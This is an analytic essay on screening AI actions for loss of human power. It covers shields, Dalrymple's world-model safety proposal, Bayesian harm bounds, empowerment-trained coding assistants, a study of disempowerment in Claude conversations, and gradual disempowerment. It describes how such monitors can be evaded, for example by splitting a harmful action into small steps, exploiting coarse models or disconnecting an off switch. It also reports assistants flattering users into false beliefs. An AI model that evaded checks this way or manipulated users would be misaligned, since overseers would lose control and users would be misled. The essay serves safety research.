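To be cautious, the shield has to compare the most power people could have under the baseline with the least they could have after the action. Suppose people in a certain cell have between 3 and 5 bits of power, and both the baseline and the action lead to that cell. The largest possible loss is 5 − 3 = 2 bits, so with a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the shield would block the action even if the action changed nothing. An action that leads to the same cell as the baseline can pass only if power varies by no more than the tolerance within that cell. Designers can therefore choose cells by grouping states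 in which people have nearly the same power, however different the states look otherwise.

The shield can avoid some of these false alarms if its model specifies which details an action doesn't change. For example, booking a meeting room doesn't affect the wiring of an off switch. The shield can therefore compare the futures with and without the booking, once with the switch connected and once with it disconnected, and it finds no loss of human power in either case. Disconnecting the switch does cause a loss if it was connected before, so the shield blocks that action. But to model how actions affect the switch, the designers have to restore the detail that the abstraction removed.

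The standard game also treats everything outside the AI as an opponent, including people, and checks whether the AI can keep the rule whatever they do. This works for a water tank but not for human power. If the shield were computed by assuming the worst about how people would use their options, they would appear unable to achieve anything and so have no power to lose. The computation has to let people try to reach their goals, and assume the worst about the AI's later behaviour and about chance. The logics for strategic ability described earlier can express this requirement, though checking it takes a lot of computation as the model grows.

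Even a correct shield may block so much that its users look for ways around it. In the two-state example, 19 out of 20 blocked actions would have had a risk of 0.01, well within the limit. Developers under pressure to make the system useful could raise the limit or relabel the cell as safe, and either change would let the dangerous action through. Splitting the cell avoids this, but developers must first find out what separates the two states, which is much harder when the states describe an institution than when they describe an off switch.

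## Dalrymple's proposal for safety features on a formal world model

A shield works only if somebody has labelled the dangerous states, and the list could be endless for a whole society. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, thinks a manageable list might be enough to keep humanity alive. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed that people and AI systems together write a formal model of the world and choose some features of its future to protect. A powerful AI would then search for plans inside the model. People would carry out a plan only if it came with a proof that those features would very probably stay within bounds.

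Dalrymple's aim is limited to getting humanity through the period in which somebody could release a catastrophically dangerous AI, leaving the harder questions about human values for later. His coarse features still have to capture more than those in any other proposal here, because his model has to cover the world instead of a water tank or a pair of aircraft.

### Features that stay near zero

Dalrymple calls his central assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means to do with what is required or forbidden). It holds that people can write an understandable list of features of how the world changes over time such that, if all of them stay near zero, humanity will very probably avoid extinction and similar disasters. Each feature is zero when nothing is wrong and becomes more negative as things get worse. The hypothesis also requires that some technology within reach of known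 science could keep the features near zero, which rules out a list containing only the rule "nothing may change".

*Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) includes an analogy from Dalrymple. You can be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. A decibel meter is a very coarse abstraction, since it gives the same reading for a lullaby and a vacuum cleaner if they are equally loud. This coarseness matters little for protecting hearing, because damage depends mostly on how loud the sound is and how long it lasts.

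The sound limit in the analogy works because scientists already know what damages hearing, but nobody has a comparable measurement for a society. The limit also protects only hearing, so someone speaking at 60 decibels can still persuade a listener to hand over their savings.

How long the features have to work also matters. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple is optimistic about finding features that keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But in the original post, Dalrymple suggests that the top-level plan might run for decades. A list of features that overlooks slow losses of power could be good enough for a few weeks but useless over decades.

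### Boundaries around people

Dalrymple's main candidates for the features are boundaries. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall and a national border. Each feature would describe a boundary and stay at zero as long as the AI's plan didn't violate that boundary.

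The mathematical version is a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. Once you know their values, learning more about the inside doesn't help you predict the outside. For a person, the blanket is roughly what reaches the body and what the body does. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's view that such features could cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which develops inside the blanket.

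A person's Markov blanket is hard to find because the variables that form it change as she moves. The air in a doorway, for example, touches her boundary only while she is standing there. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, a participant concedes that nobody knows in advance which variables form an agent's blanket if the model doesn't fix where the agent will be, but still thinks that boundaries are basically Markov blankets once the agent's location is given. A model would therefore have to track where people are before it could be used to protect them.

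In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says he wants to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. The last two come close to protecting human power. He agrees that boundaries won't be enough and that the list would need separate entries for things like clean air and water.

For a power screen, the main gap is that much of people's power depends on things outside their bodies. The office assistant, for example, can reserve every meeting room without touching anybody. Dalrymple accepts that boundaries might also surround institutions and nations, which would help. But a commenter on the same dialogue points out that boundaries of property and local government depend on law and custom, so somebody has to choose among several possible ones. In the office, somebody would have to decide in advance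 whether a team has a claim to a room it hasn't booked.

### Models at several levels of detail

The world model would link descriptions at different scales, from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a robot in a room. The model can usually ignore the molecules, but if the robot is running a chemistry experiment, the model has to include the chemistry to make sure that nothing explodes.

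This would let a screen use large cells most of the time and add detail where a plan requires it. For the off switch, the model could record only whether the AI is running, and add detail about the wall containing the wire if a plan involves drilling into it. But something at the coarse level has to trigger the added detail, and a coarse description of the wall that omits the wire provides no trigger.

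Boundaries could also help to build the coarse levels. In Dalrymple's example, a model divides flowing water into cells and keeps only the net flow across each cell's surface. Net flow is a good summary for predicting where the water goes, but there may be no equally good summary of interactions between people, since one sentence can matter more than a thousand others.

### Can anyone check a plan against the world?

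In a 2023 online discussion of the proposal, a critic doubted that anyone could check a plan against such a large model. Existing tools for checking trained agents first build a table of states and transitions by querying the agent's neural network. With a world model, the checker would either run out of time and miss some combinations of states and actions, or have to merge states, in which case the result would depend on the quality of the coarse-graining.

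Dalrymple replied that a computer can calculate sound bounds in finite time even for a model with infinitely many states, using ranges of probabilities like those in robust shields. If the bounds turned out to be too loose to justify trusting a plan, the plan would never leave the box, and the project would fail without hurting anyone. He didn't expect existing checking methods to scale well, and thought AI would have to help search for proofs. He considered building the world model the hardest part, and put the chance of the whole proposal working in time at about 30 per cent.

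His reply is convincing about simplifying the formal model into cells that a computer can check, but not about simplifying reality into the formal model. If the formal model records whether the off switch is connected but the cells merge the connected and disconnected cases, a sound method gives a wide range for human control, and the plan fails the check. If the formal model leaves out the connection, the range can be narrow and wrong, and the plan can then pass with a valid proof.

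To guard against this, Dalrymple would use a set of models instead of one and require a plan to meet the limits in all of them. The hope, as a commenter on his post summed it up, is that any harm an AI tries to hide will show up in at least one model.

Such a set can reveal a danger that none of its members predicts alone. Suppose one model predicts that a plan has a 0.5 chance of giving an AI access to the power grid, but that the access would be harmless. Another predicts that the AI won't get access, but that if it did, it would have a 0.5 chance of causing a blackout. Neither model predicts a risk of a blackout. A check that takes the worst prediction at each step gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But, like an ensemble, the set can't recover a detail that all its models leave out.

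Kolly and Segerie accept that sets of models don't solve the problem of unknown unknowns. Such sets do help with known unknowns, such as a market crash whose probability nobody can estimate. Dalrymple expects few exploitable gaps in established physics, which is plausible, but knowledge of how institutions work is much patchier.

Computer security shows how much the model might need to contain. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* considers a screen meant to reliably list the programs running on a computer. An AI could tamper with the list by using an undiscovered software flaw. To prevent this, the model would have to include every such flaw, or the designers would have to verify all the hardware and software. The commenter also suggests a simple model that quickly reports a possible flaw whenever the AI does something unfamiliar. This worst-case abstraction would probably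 catch the tampering but raise many false alarms.

In 2022, Dalrymple argued that if any of his hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment. This seems right for the hypothesis that checking is feasible, because if it is false, no proof will be found. It is much less clear for the hypothesis that the list of safety features is adequate, because a plan can provably satisfy an inadequate list. His design does include AI services that look for futures that meet the current requirements but that people would strongly disapprove of. These services could find many gaps in the list, as long as the model represents whatever people would object to.

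### Persuasion

An AI could also reduce people's power without crossing any physical boundary. Another critic in the 2023 discussion gave the example of AI-driven persuasion that leaves everybody effectively insane. A check would have to detect when an argument was leading people towards something wrong. The critic doubted this was possible before people had specified human values or worked out what good philosophical reasoning is.

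A Markov blanket doesn't distinguish a lecture from a confidence trick, because both reach a person through sights and sounds, which have to pass through the blanket. Critch proposes a boundary around people's ability to decide for themselves whether to correct an AI. An AI would violate it by interfering with their perceptions or thoughts in a way that reduces their autonomy. This seems the right thing to protect, but a model can detect the violation only if it represents how people make up their minds.

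Dalrymple's answer has three parts:

- The AI never has to persuade anyone that its goals are good. It submits a plan and a proof that the plan meets a specification, which people wrote beforehand with help from AI systems no smarter than themselves.
- The plan loses points for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI.
- The model leaves human decisions deliberately uncertain, giving a range of possible reactions without saying how likely each one is.

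The third part addresses a problem with the second. An AI that has to keep the world on course may take control to do so, as Yudkowsky objected to Armstrong's list of measurements. Dalrymple argues that if the AI can't predict how people will react to being controlled, the best way to limit the largest possible deviation is to leave them alone. He acknowledges that somebody could misuse the system by replacing this uncertainty with a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language.

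The critic still didn't see how to define deviation so that the rule would allow butterfly effects but forbid propaganda. Another participant suggested calculating the plan's score as if the variables the AI should leave alone had kept their normal values. The AI would then gain nothing by changing them or by holding them steady.

Leaving human behaviour uncertain removes a reason to manipulate people, because the planner can't count on any message working. But it also makes manipulation harder to detect. Suppose people would vote to keep a safeguard with probability 0.6 if an AI said nothing, and 0.1 after a month of its messages. A model that leaves the vote completely open allows any probability from 0 to 1 in both cases. As with shields, comparing the two worst cases shows no loss, while comparing the best case with the worst flags every plan.

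The danger is therefore greatest when an AI talks to people for some other reason. Kolly and Segerie list talking with a patient as one of the jobs the top-level plan could give to narrower AI agents. An agent can't do this well without predicting how patients react, and the top-level model leaves such predictions out.

The proposal's main protection against lasting mistakes is that the AI's plans expire after a set time, so people can regularly change course. Dalrymple noted that this works only if most people remain physically and mentally intact. If an AI has persuaded them to renew every plan, the plans still expire on schedule, but this no longer gives people much control.

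### Can any finite list be enough?

A commenter on the compilation about boundaries argued that no finite set of rules could guarantee humanity's survival. The commenter's examples included a surgeon, who has to cut through a patient's skin, and killing Hitler in 1940. In both cases, a strict rule would forbid something good. Dalrymple also uses the surgeon example, and says that boundaries need a way to account for consent, which he doesn't yet know how to express mathematically. But these false alarms make the rules less useful without showing that people who followed them would die out, and Dalrymple claims only that the rules would keep people safe.

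The commenter's third example is a false negative. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. The AI never crosses anyone's boundary. Somebody replied that it would be breaking a promise, which could count as theft. That might cover the final step, but people had already lost their power when they forgot how to run the economy, and they would have lost it even if the AI had kept its promise.

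The designers could add a feature that tracks whether people can still run essential systems, which would deal with the example, but only because somebody thought of it. D’Alessandro (2024) argues more broadly in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI can follow moral rules and still not be safe. Dalrymple's hypothesis seems more believable in a weaker version, where a list covers the known dangers for a short time and people keep revising it, than in one where a fixed list lasts for decades.

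### Bounding harm over plausible theories

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a related check in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The system learns which theories of the world fit its data and checks each action as it comes up, instead of proving that a whole plan is safe in a model that people have written. One of the theories is assumed to be correct, though nobody knows which. If an action's risk is acceptable under even the most pessimistic theory, its actual risk is therefore acceptable too.

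Considering every theory would block almost every action, so the system ignores very unlikely theories. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. Here is an invented example with α = 0.05.

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Predicted risk of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | Yes |
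| C | 0.08 | 0.40 | Yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | No |

The weighted average of the four predictions is 0.062, so a screen using the average would pass the action at a limit of 0.1. The cautious screen rejects it because the highest risk among the theories kept is 0.40.

The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this highest figure is never below the true risk, provided that

α < δ × (the probability that the true theory had before any data).

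If the true theory started with a probability of 0.001 and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, α has to be below 0.00005, so the system has to take some very unlikely theories into account. In the paper's simulation, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action. The true theory of a whole society would probably start with a far smaller probability than 0.001, so a screen with this guarantee might never allow any action.

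Keeping many theories can help the system avoid tampering with records of harm before any tampering has occurred. The theory that harm has occurred and the theory that somebody has recorded harm make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data cannot separate them. If α is low enough, the system keeps both, and it can avoid tampering if either theory classes it as harmful. Similarly, a screen for actions that reduce human power could use both the theory that people are in control and the theory that they merely report being in control.

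The guarantee doesn't hold if the true theory isn't among the candidates. With independent data from a fixed source, the system then becomes increasingly confident in whichever theories come closest to predicting the data, even though they may be bad at predicting harm. If no theory includes the off switch's connection, more data of the same kind will only strengthen the belief that the switch nearly always works. One open problem the paper lists is finding bounds that need only partial explanations of the world, which might relax the requirement that one theory gets everything right.

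### What became of the programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) hired Dalrymple to develop his ideas in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which has run since mid-2024. The programme's original goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

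ARIA had been about to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's workflow, but in November 2025 it stopped the selection and put more effort into the mathematical tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that it also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems controlled by software. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI, but rapid progress had undermined its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

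Nora Ammann took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme is building open-source tools that help groups of AI agents write formal models, specifications and proofs, and will apply them first to cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight security projects. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The programme ends in late 2027.

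Parts of the new plan would still be useful for screening out actions that reduce human power. The specifications can include an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and a monitor would check whether new observations fit the model. The monitor could reveal some of what the model leaves out, but it would not detect a disconnected switch if nobody pressed it.

None of this has tested the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, and ARIA's reasons for changing direction did not include evidence against it. Proving that a firewall works shows that AI can help produce proofs about software, but not that a list of features can protect a society. One project modelled pharmaceutical supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry. This is some evidence about how well people can model a complicated system, but the project aims to lower costs and make deliveries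 on time.

Kolly and Segerie suggested starting with something small, a version of Super Mario that used sets of models. Reviewing the plan two years later, one of them wrote that nobody seemed to have built this version, and called the lack of prototypes their main concern. A direct test of the hypothesis could be just as small. Researchers could build a detailed simulation of a toy society, fix a list of features in advance, and have a planner search for profitable plans that keep every feature near zero. They could then measure how much power the people in the detailed simulation had lost.

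## Loss of influence in everyday use of language models

Language-model assistants already write people's code, emails and messages to their partners, so researchers can look for losses of influence in real use as well as in toy worlds. But an assistant usually has only the text to work from, so everyone who has typed the same words falls into the same cell, even if their circumstances differ.

### Writing only what is predictable

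Programmers who use coding assistants often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to stop before guessing. It fills in code to which another language model assigns high probability and leaves the rest to the programmer.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To make a training example, Ellis and colleagues cut a finished program at a random point and decide how much of the next part the assistant should learn to write. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the probabilities that the other model gives to the actual next tokens, they choose the largest number of tokens *n* for which

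*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>* > 2<sup>−η</sup>.

The designer picks η, and η = 1 gives a cut-off of 0.5. Here is how the rule works on four tokens:

| Token | Probability | Product so far | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.648 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.194 | No |

The assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

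The method relates to empowerment because the information that a person's next token carries about the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about that token. If a model could easily have guessed the token, typing it gives the person hardly any influence by this measure, so the assistant may as well type it. The method needs no user ratings or estimates of users' goals.

In a simulation, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. On average, the new assistant nearly tripled the programmer's success rate compared with assistants trained on completions whose length did not depend on how predictable the text was.

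Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Trained to stop | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
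| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Of the 18 people, 78 per cent said they would rather use the assistant trained to stop, and 61 per cent found its suggestions more relevant, though the second result could easily be chance. Deletions probably fell because the suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from the trained assistant, 22 per cent compared with 16 per cent for the other. The study is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less, but it didn't measure their control over the finished program.

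The people in the study also used a much looser cut-off than the simulation. The simulated programmer worked with a cut-off of about 0.80, while people in a pilot tended to prefer 0.0625. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the stricter cut-off allows two tokens and the looser one allows 26. The settings people enjoy using may therefore be a poor guide to how much they should delegate.

### Predictable but binding

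Predictability measures how well a model can guess what someone will write, not how much depends on what they write. Suppose a tenant is replying to a landlord, and the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a sentence agreeing to another year's lease. That probability is well above a cut-off of 0.5, so the assistant learns to write the sentence.

The uncertainty about the tenant's answer is only 0.29 bits. But the tenant is free to agree or refuse, so the choice is worth 1 bit by Heitzig and Potham's measure, counting only the two answers as goals. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, a screen based on uncertainty would let the assistant answer, while a screen based on Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop it.

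In a text editor this hardly matters, because the tenant can delete the sentence before sending the letter. But Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that take predictable actions automatically. Such an assistant might send the letter without giving the tenant a chance to refuse.

The figure of 0.95 is also an average over everyone whose letter starts the same way. A tenant who has just accepted a job in another city will almost certainly refuse, but the letter doesn't mention the job. Similarly, in the coding experiment, the model that judged predictability received the program so far but not the problem the programmer was trying to solve.

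The method can also stop at choices that don't matter, such as whether a programmer calls a variable "total", "sum" or "amount". The name is hard to predict but doesn't change what the program does. Empowerment has the same weakness, as the board of seven useless toggles showed. To avoid it in one game, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts only control over the agent's inventory. It leaves out the agent's health because full control over health would include the ability to damage it.

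A designer could deal with many binding actions by listing them. If an assistant always asked before it sent, signed, paid or deleted anything, the tenant would get to decide even when the answer was predictable. The list would miss some cases, such as a casual message that a court later treats as a promise.

### Looking for disempowerment in real conversations

Critics of Dalrymple's proposal worried about AI systems that weaken people through persuasion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related effects in 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025.

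In the study's terms, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or does next, so the study mostly measured the potential for each problem. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

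| Potential for | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions that might make these problems worse: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

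Most users asked the assistant what to do, whether they were right, or what to write, and usually accepted the answer. They weren't resisting pressure from it. The assistant most often distorted beliefs through flattery, emphatically agreeing that a user was under surveillance or had a divine mission.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to regret something they had done with the assistant's help, such as sending a message it had drafted. These rates are probably too low, since users don't always return to report bad outcomes.

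This definition differs considerably from one that treats human power as the range of outcomes a person can attain. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is not situationally disempowered, although he has few options, but someone who lets an assistant misstate their views in a public comment is situationally disempowered, even if they could have written the comment themselves. The study would therefore miss an AI that took away people's options while leaving their beliefs accurate.

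### How reliable are the ratings?

A small language model first discarded conversations that looked irrelevant, leaving 110,233. A larger one then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. To check the larger model, a person rated 50 conversations in seven categories, giving 350 labels. The model gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy, because a model that always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe".

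In a separate check, the small model discarded 11.7 per cent of the conversations that the larger one rated as having moderate or severe potential. These false negatives occur before the main classifier runs.

False alarms could matter more for the rarest results. Severe distortion of beliefs was found in about 1,140 conversations, or 1 per cent of those that passed the first filter. Fifty labelled conversations per category are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would be enough to produce the whole figure. Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not precise estimates. The summaries of what users and the assistant wrote are better evidence that the problem exists than the rates are of how common it is.

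Users' own ratings would be a poor substitute, because people who have been misled often don't know it. People gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when users seemed to regret an action, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

Training on such preferences doesn't reliably fix the problem either. When Sharma and colleagues used a model of human preferences to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts, the share of disempowering answers barely changed.

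They also found, in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But they couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in the assistant, in its users, or just in the kind of people who leave ratings.

### What one transcript leaves out

Suppose one person asks an assistant to word a difficult message to his sister, and another asks for help with every message to her family for a year, opening a new conversation each time. Any one of her transcripts could be identical to his, and a classifier that receives only one conversation would then have to give both the same rating. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

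A record that covers several conversations could distinguish the two people. A running count of the decisions each had handed over to the assistant, kept where they could inspect or delete it, would be enough to put them in different cells, without storing everything they wrote. But the count would omit decisions handed over to a different assistant.

A transcript also doesn't show what the user would have done without the assistant. Someone who lets an assistant decide whether to end a relationship might otherwise have thought it over alone, or might have obeyed a domineering friend. The assistant reduces the person's influence in the first case but perhaps not in the second. Sharma and colleagues suggest interviews and randomised trials, which could help establish this baseline. A screen would have a harder task than their classifier because it would have to judge a reply before the user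 reacted to it.

### Helping one person at another's expense

The transcript also contains little about people other than the user. Some users in the study asked for complete romantic scripts, with instructions on when to reply and how to manipulate the other person. The classifier rated the effect on the user, not on the person who received the messages.

The first filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues think an assistant should not empower people to do harm. This exclusion makes sense for a study of users, but it removes some of the conversations that posed the greatest risk to other people. They leave the question of how users disempower one another to future work.

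The grid worlds of Yang and colleagues show how bystanders can lose influence without any malice on the assistant's part. In one, the assistant pushes boxes towards the bystander's destination and then stands on it for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moves because the user has no reason to go there.

A screen that compares each action with doing nothing would pass the second assistant, because leaving the box alone is doing nothing. Yang and colleagues instead compared that assistant with one that acts at random, which will sometimes free the bystander by accident. So whether the assistant counts as having harmed the trapped bystander depends on the baseline.

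The assistant's objective mattered most when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and tried to serve it then reduced the bystander's influence in 96 per cent of layouts, compared with 27 per cent for one that tried to increase the user's influence. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant already assumes random movement when it calculates the user's influence, so it gains less by freezing anyone.

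An assistant trained to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence was tested in 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user had harmed the bystander. It increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. This approach requires information about who the bystanders are and what they can do, and a language model given only one side of a family argument may have little more than the other relatives' names.

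### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI ever tried to take it. Two of them also worked on the conversation study.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

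If AI systems can do the same work better or more cheaply, organisations that keep people in charge will tend to lose out to those that don't. As people become less necessary, their wages, votes and protests give them less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

Fixing the problem in one area can make it worse in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. A model that represents people's economic position only by household income would not show this loss of influence.

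Each AI system involved might be doing exactly what its owner asked. This makes the problem hard to screen for, because there may be no single action that looks worth blocking.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lose influence, as gradual scenarios like this one assume. This is a fair challenge to the prediction of a permanent catastrophe, since people who are losing their jobs might, for example, force governments to slow AI down. But even if the process stopped halfway, a screen would still have to deal with small losses that accumulate.

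### A hundred actions that all pass

The screen with a 1 per cent tolerance passes every action that reduces people's remaining influence by 0.9 per cent. After *n* such actions, people have 0.991<sup>*n*</sup> of their original influence.

| Actions | Influence left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 77 | 50% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 250 | 10% |

An assistant can also get a larger action past the screen by splitting it into steps. An action that reduces human influence by 3 per cent would fail, but four steps that each reduce it by 0.76 per cent would pass and have the same result. The protection the tolerance gives therefore depends on what the model counts as one action.

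Yang and colleagues prove that such losses leave a bystander worse off overall if their minimum total exceeds everything the bystander could gain elsewhere. To calculate this minimum, they count the assistant's actions that help the user and harm the bystander, subtract the number the reference assistant would take, and multiply the difference by the minimum loss from each action. For example, 40 extra actions that each cause a loss of at least 0.05 units add up to a loss of at least 2 units, so gains of 1.5 units can't make up for them.

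The obvious remedy is a cumulative budget, like the one that robust shields use for risk. If the total loss is capped at 5 per cent, the screen passes five actions that each remove 0.9 per cent of the remaining power and blocks the sixth, which would bring the total to 5.3 per cent. An assistant that returns what it took, such as a meeting room, can have that part of the budget back, but giving somebody else a different room shouldn't count.

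The budget has to cover a long period. If it resets every year, people could lose 5 per cent of their influence a year and have 36 per cent left after 20 years. The budget also has to cover many systems. A thousand assistants could each reduce people's influence by 0.05 per cent, far below the limit, and together leave them with 61 per cent of it.

Even a shared budget can fail if the model is too coarse to register small losses. If the model rounds every loss to the nearest whole per cent, an action that reduces people's influence by 0.4 per cent counts as zero. After a hundred such actions, people would have lost about a third of their influence, but the budget would be untouched. Measuring their influence directly from time to time would reveal the error, but adding up the predicted losses would not.

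### Whose share of the loss?

A shared budget needs a way to assign each action its share of a loss, which can be difficult. Suppose a union loses its bargaining power once more than 60 of an industry's 100 companies can replace strikers with AI, and all 100 buy the software. No single purchase changes the outcome, as with the two AIs that would each finish a task if the other stopped. A screen that compares each purchase with doing nothing therefore attributes none of the loss to any company.

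By contrast, if exactly 61 companies buy it, any one of them could restore the union's power by not buying. The screen therefore attributes the entire loss to each company, and the total comes to 61 times the actual harm.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides responsibility more fairly by averaging a company's effect over every order in which the companies could have acted. When all 100 buy the software, each is responsible for 1 per cent of the loss. But if the union has lost half its power, each company's share is 0.5 per cent of that power, which is within a tolerance of 1 per cent. Even a correct division doesn't help if the screen judges each share separately, so somebody has to add up the shares and be able to stop the next purchase.

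### Measuring influence across society

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence with society-wide indicators. For the economy, these include AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they include how much widely read or watched material still comes from people. Kulveit and colleagues also propose legal complexity as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand the law.

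These numbers could show a slow decline that no individual screen detects. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, there is often no outside standard for how well a society serves its people. A rise in AI's share of decisions might mean that people have lost control, or that they have handed over work they never wanted.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many people belong to decisive coalitions, which are groups able to settle a decision. This can show more than a headcount. If a committee of seven decides by majority and replaces its members with AI systems one at a time, the human share falls by the same amount with each replacement. But the four people left after three replacements can still outvote the AI systems if they agree, and the fourth replacement removes that ability.

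Even this count misses people who approve whatever an AI recommends. A loan officer might officially make every loan decision at a bank, although she hasn't rejected a recommendation in years and no longer knows how to assess an application herself.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. For example, a hospital could allocate its beds without the AI for a day. This would test a power that nobody has been using, much like pressing an off switch to see whether it still works. The test would have to happen regularly, while the staff who remember how to do the job are still there to teach the others.
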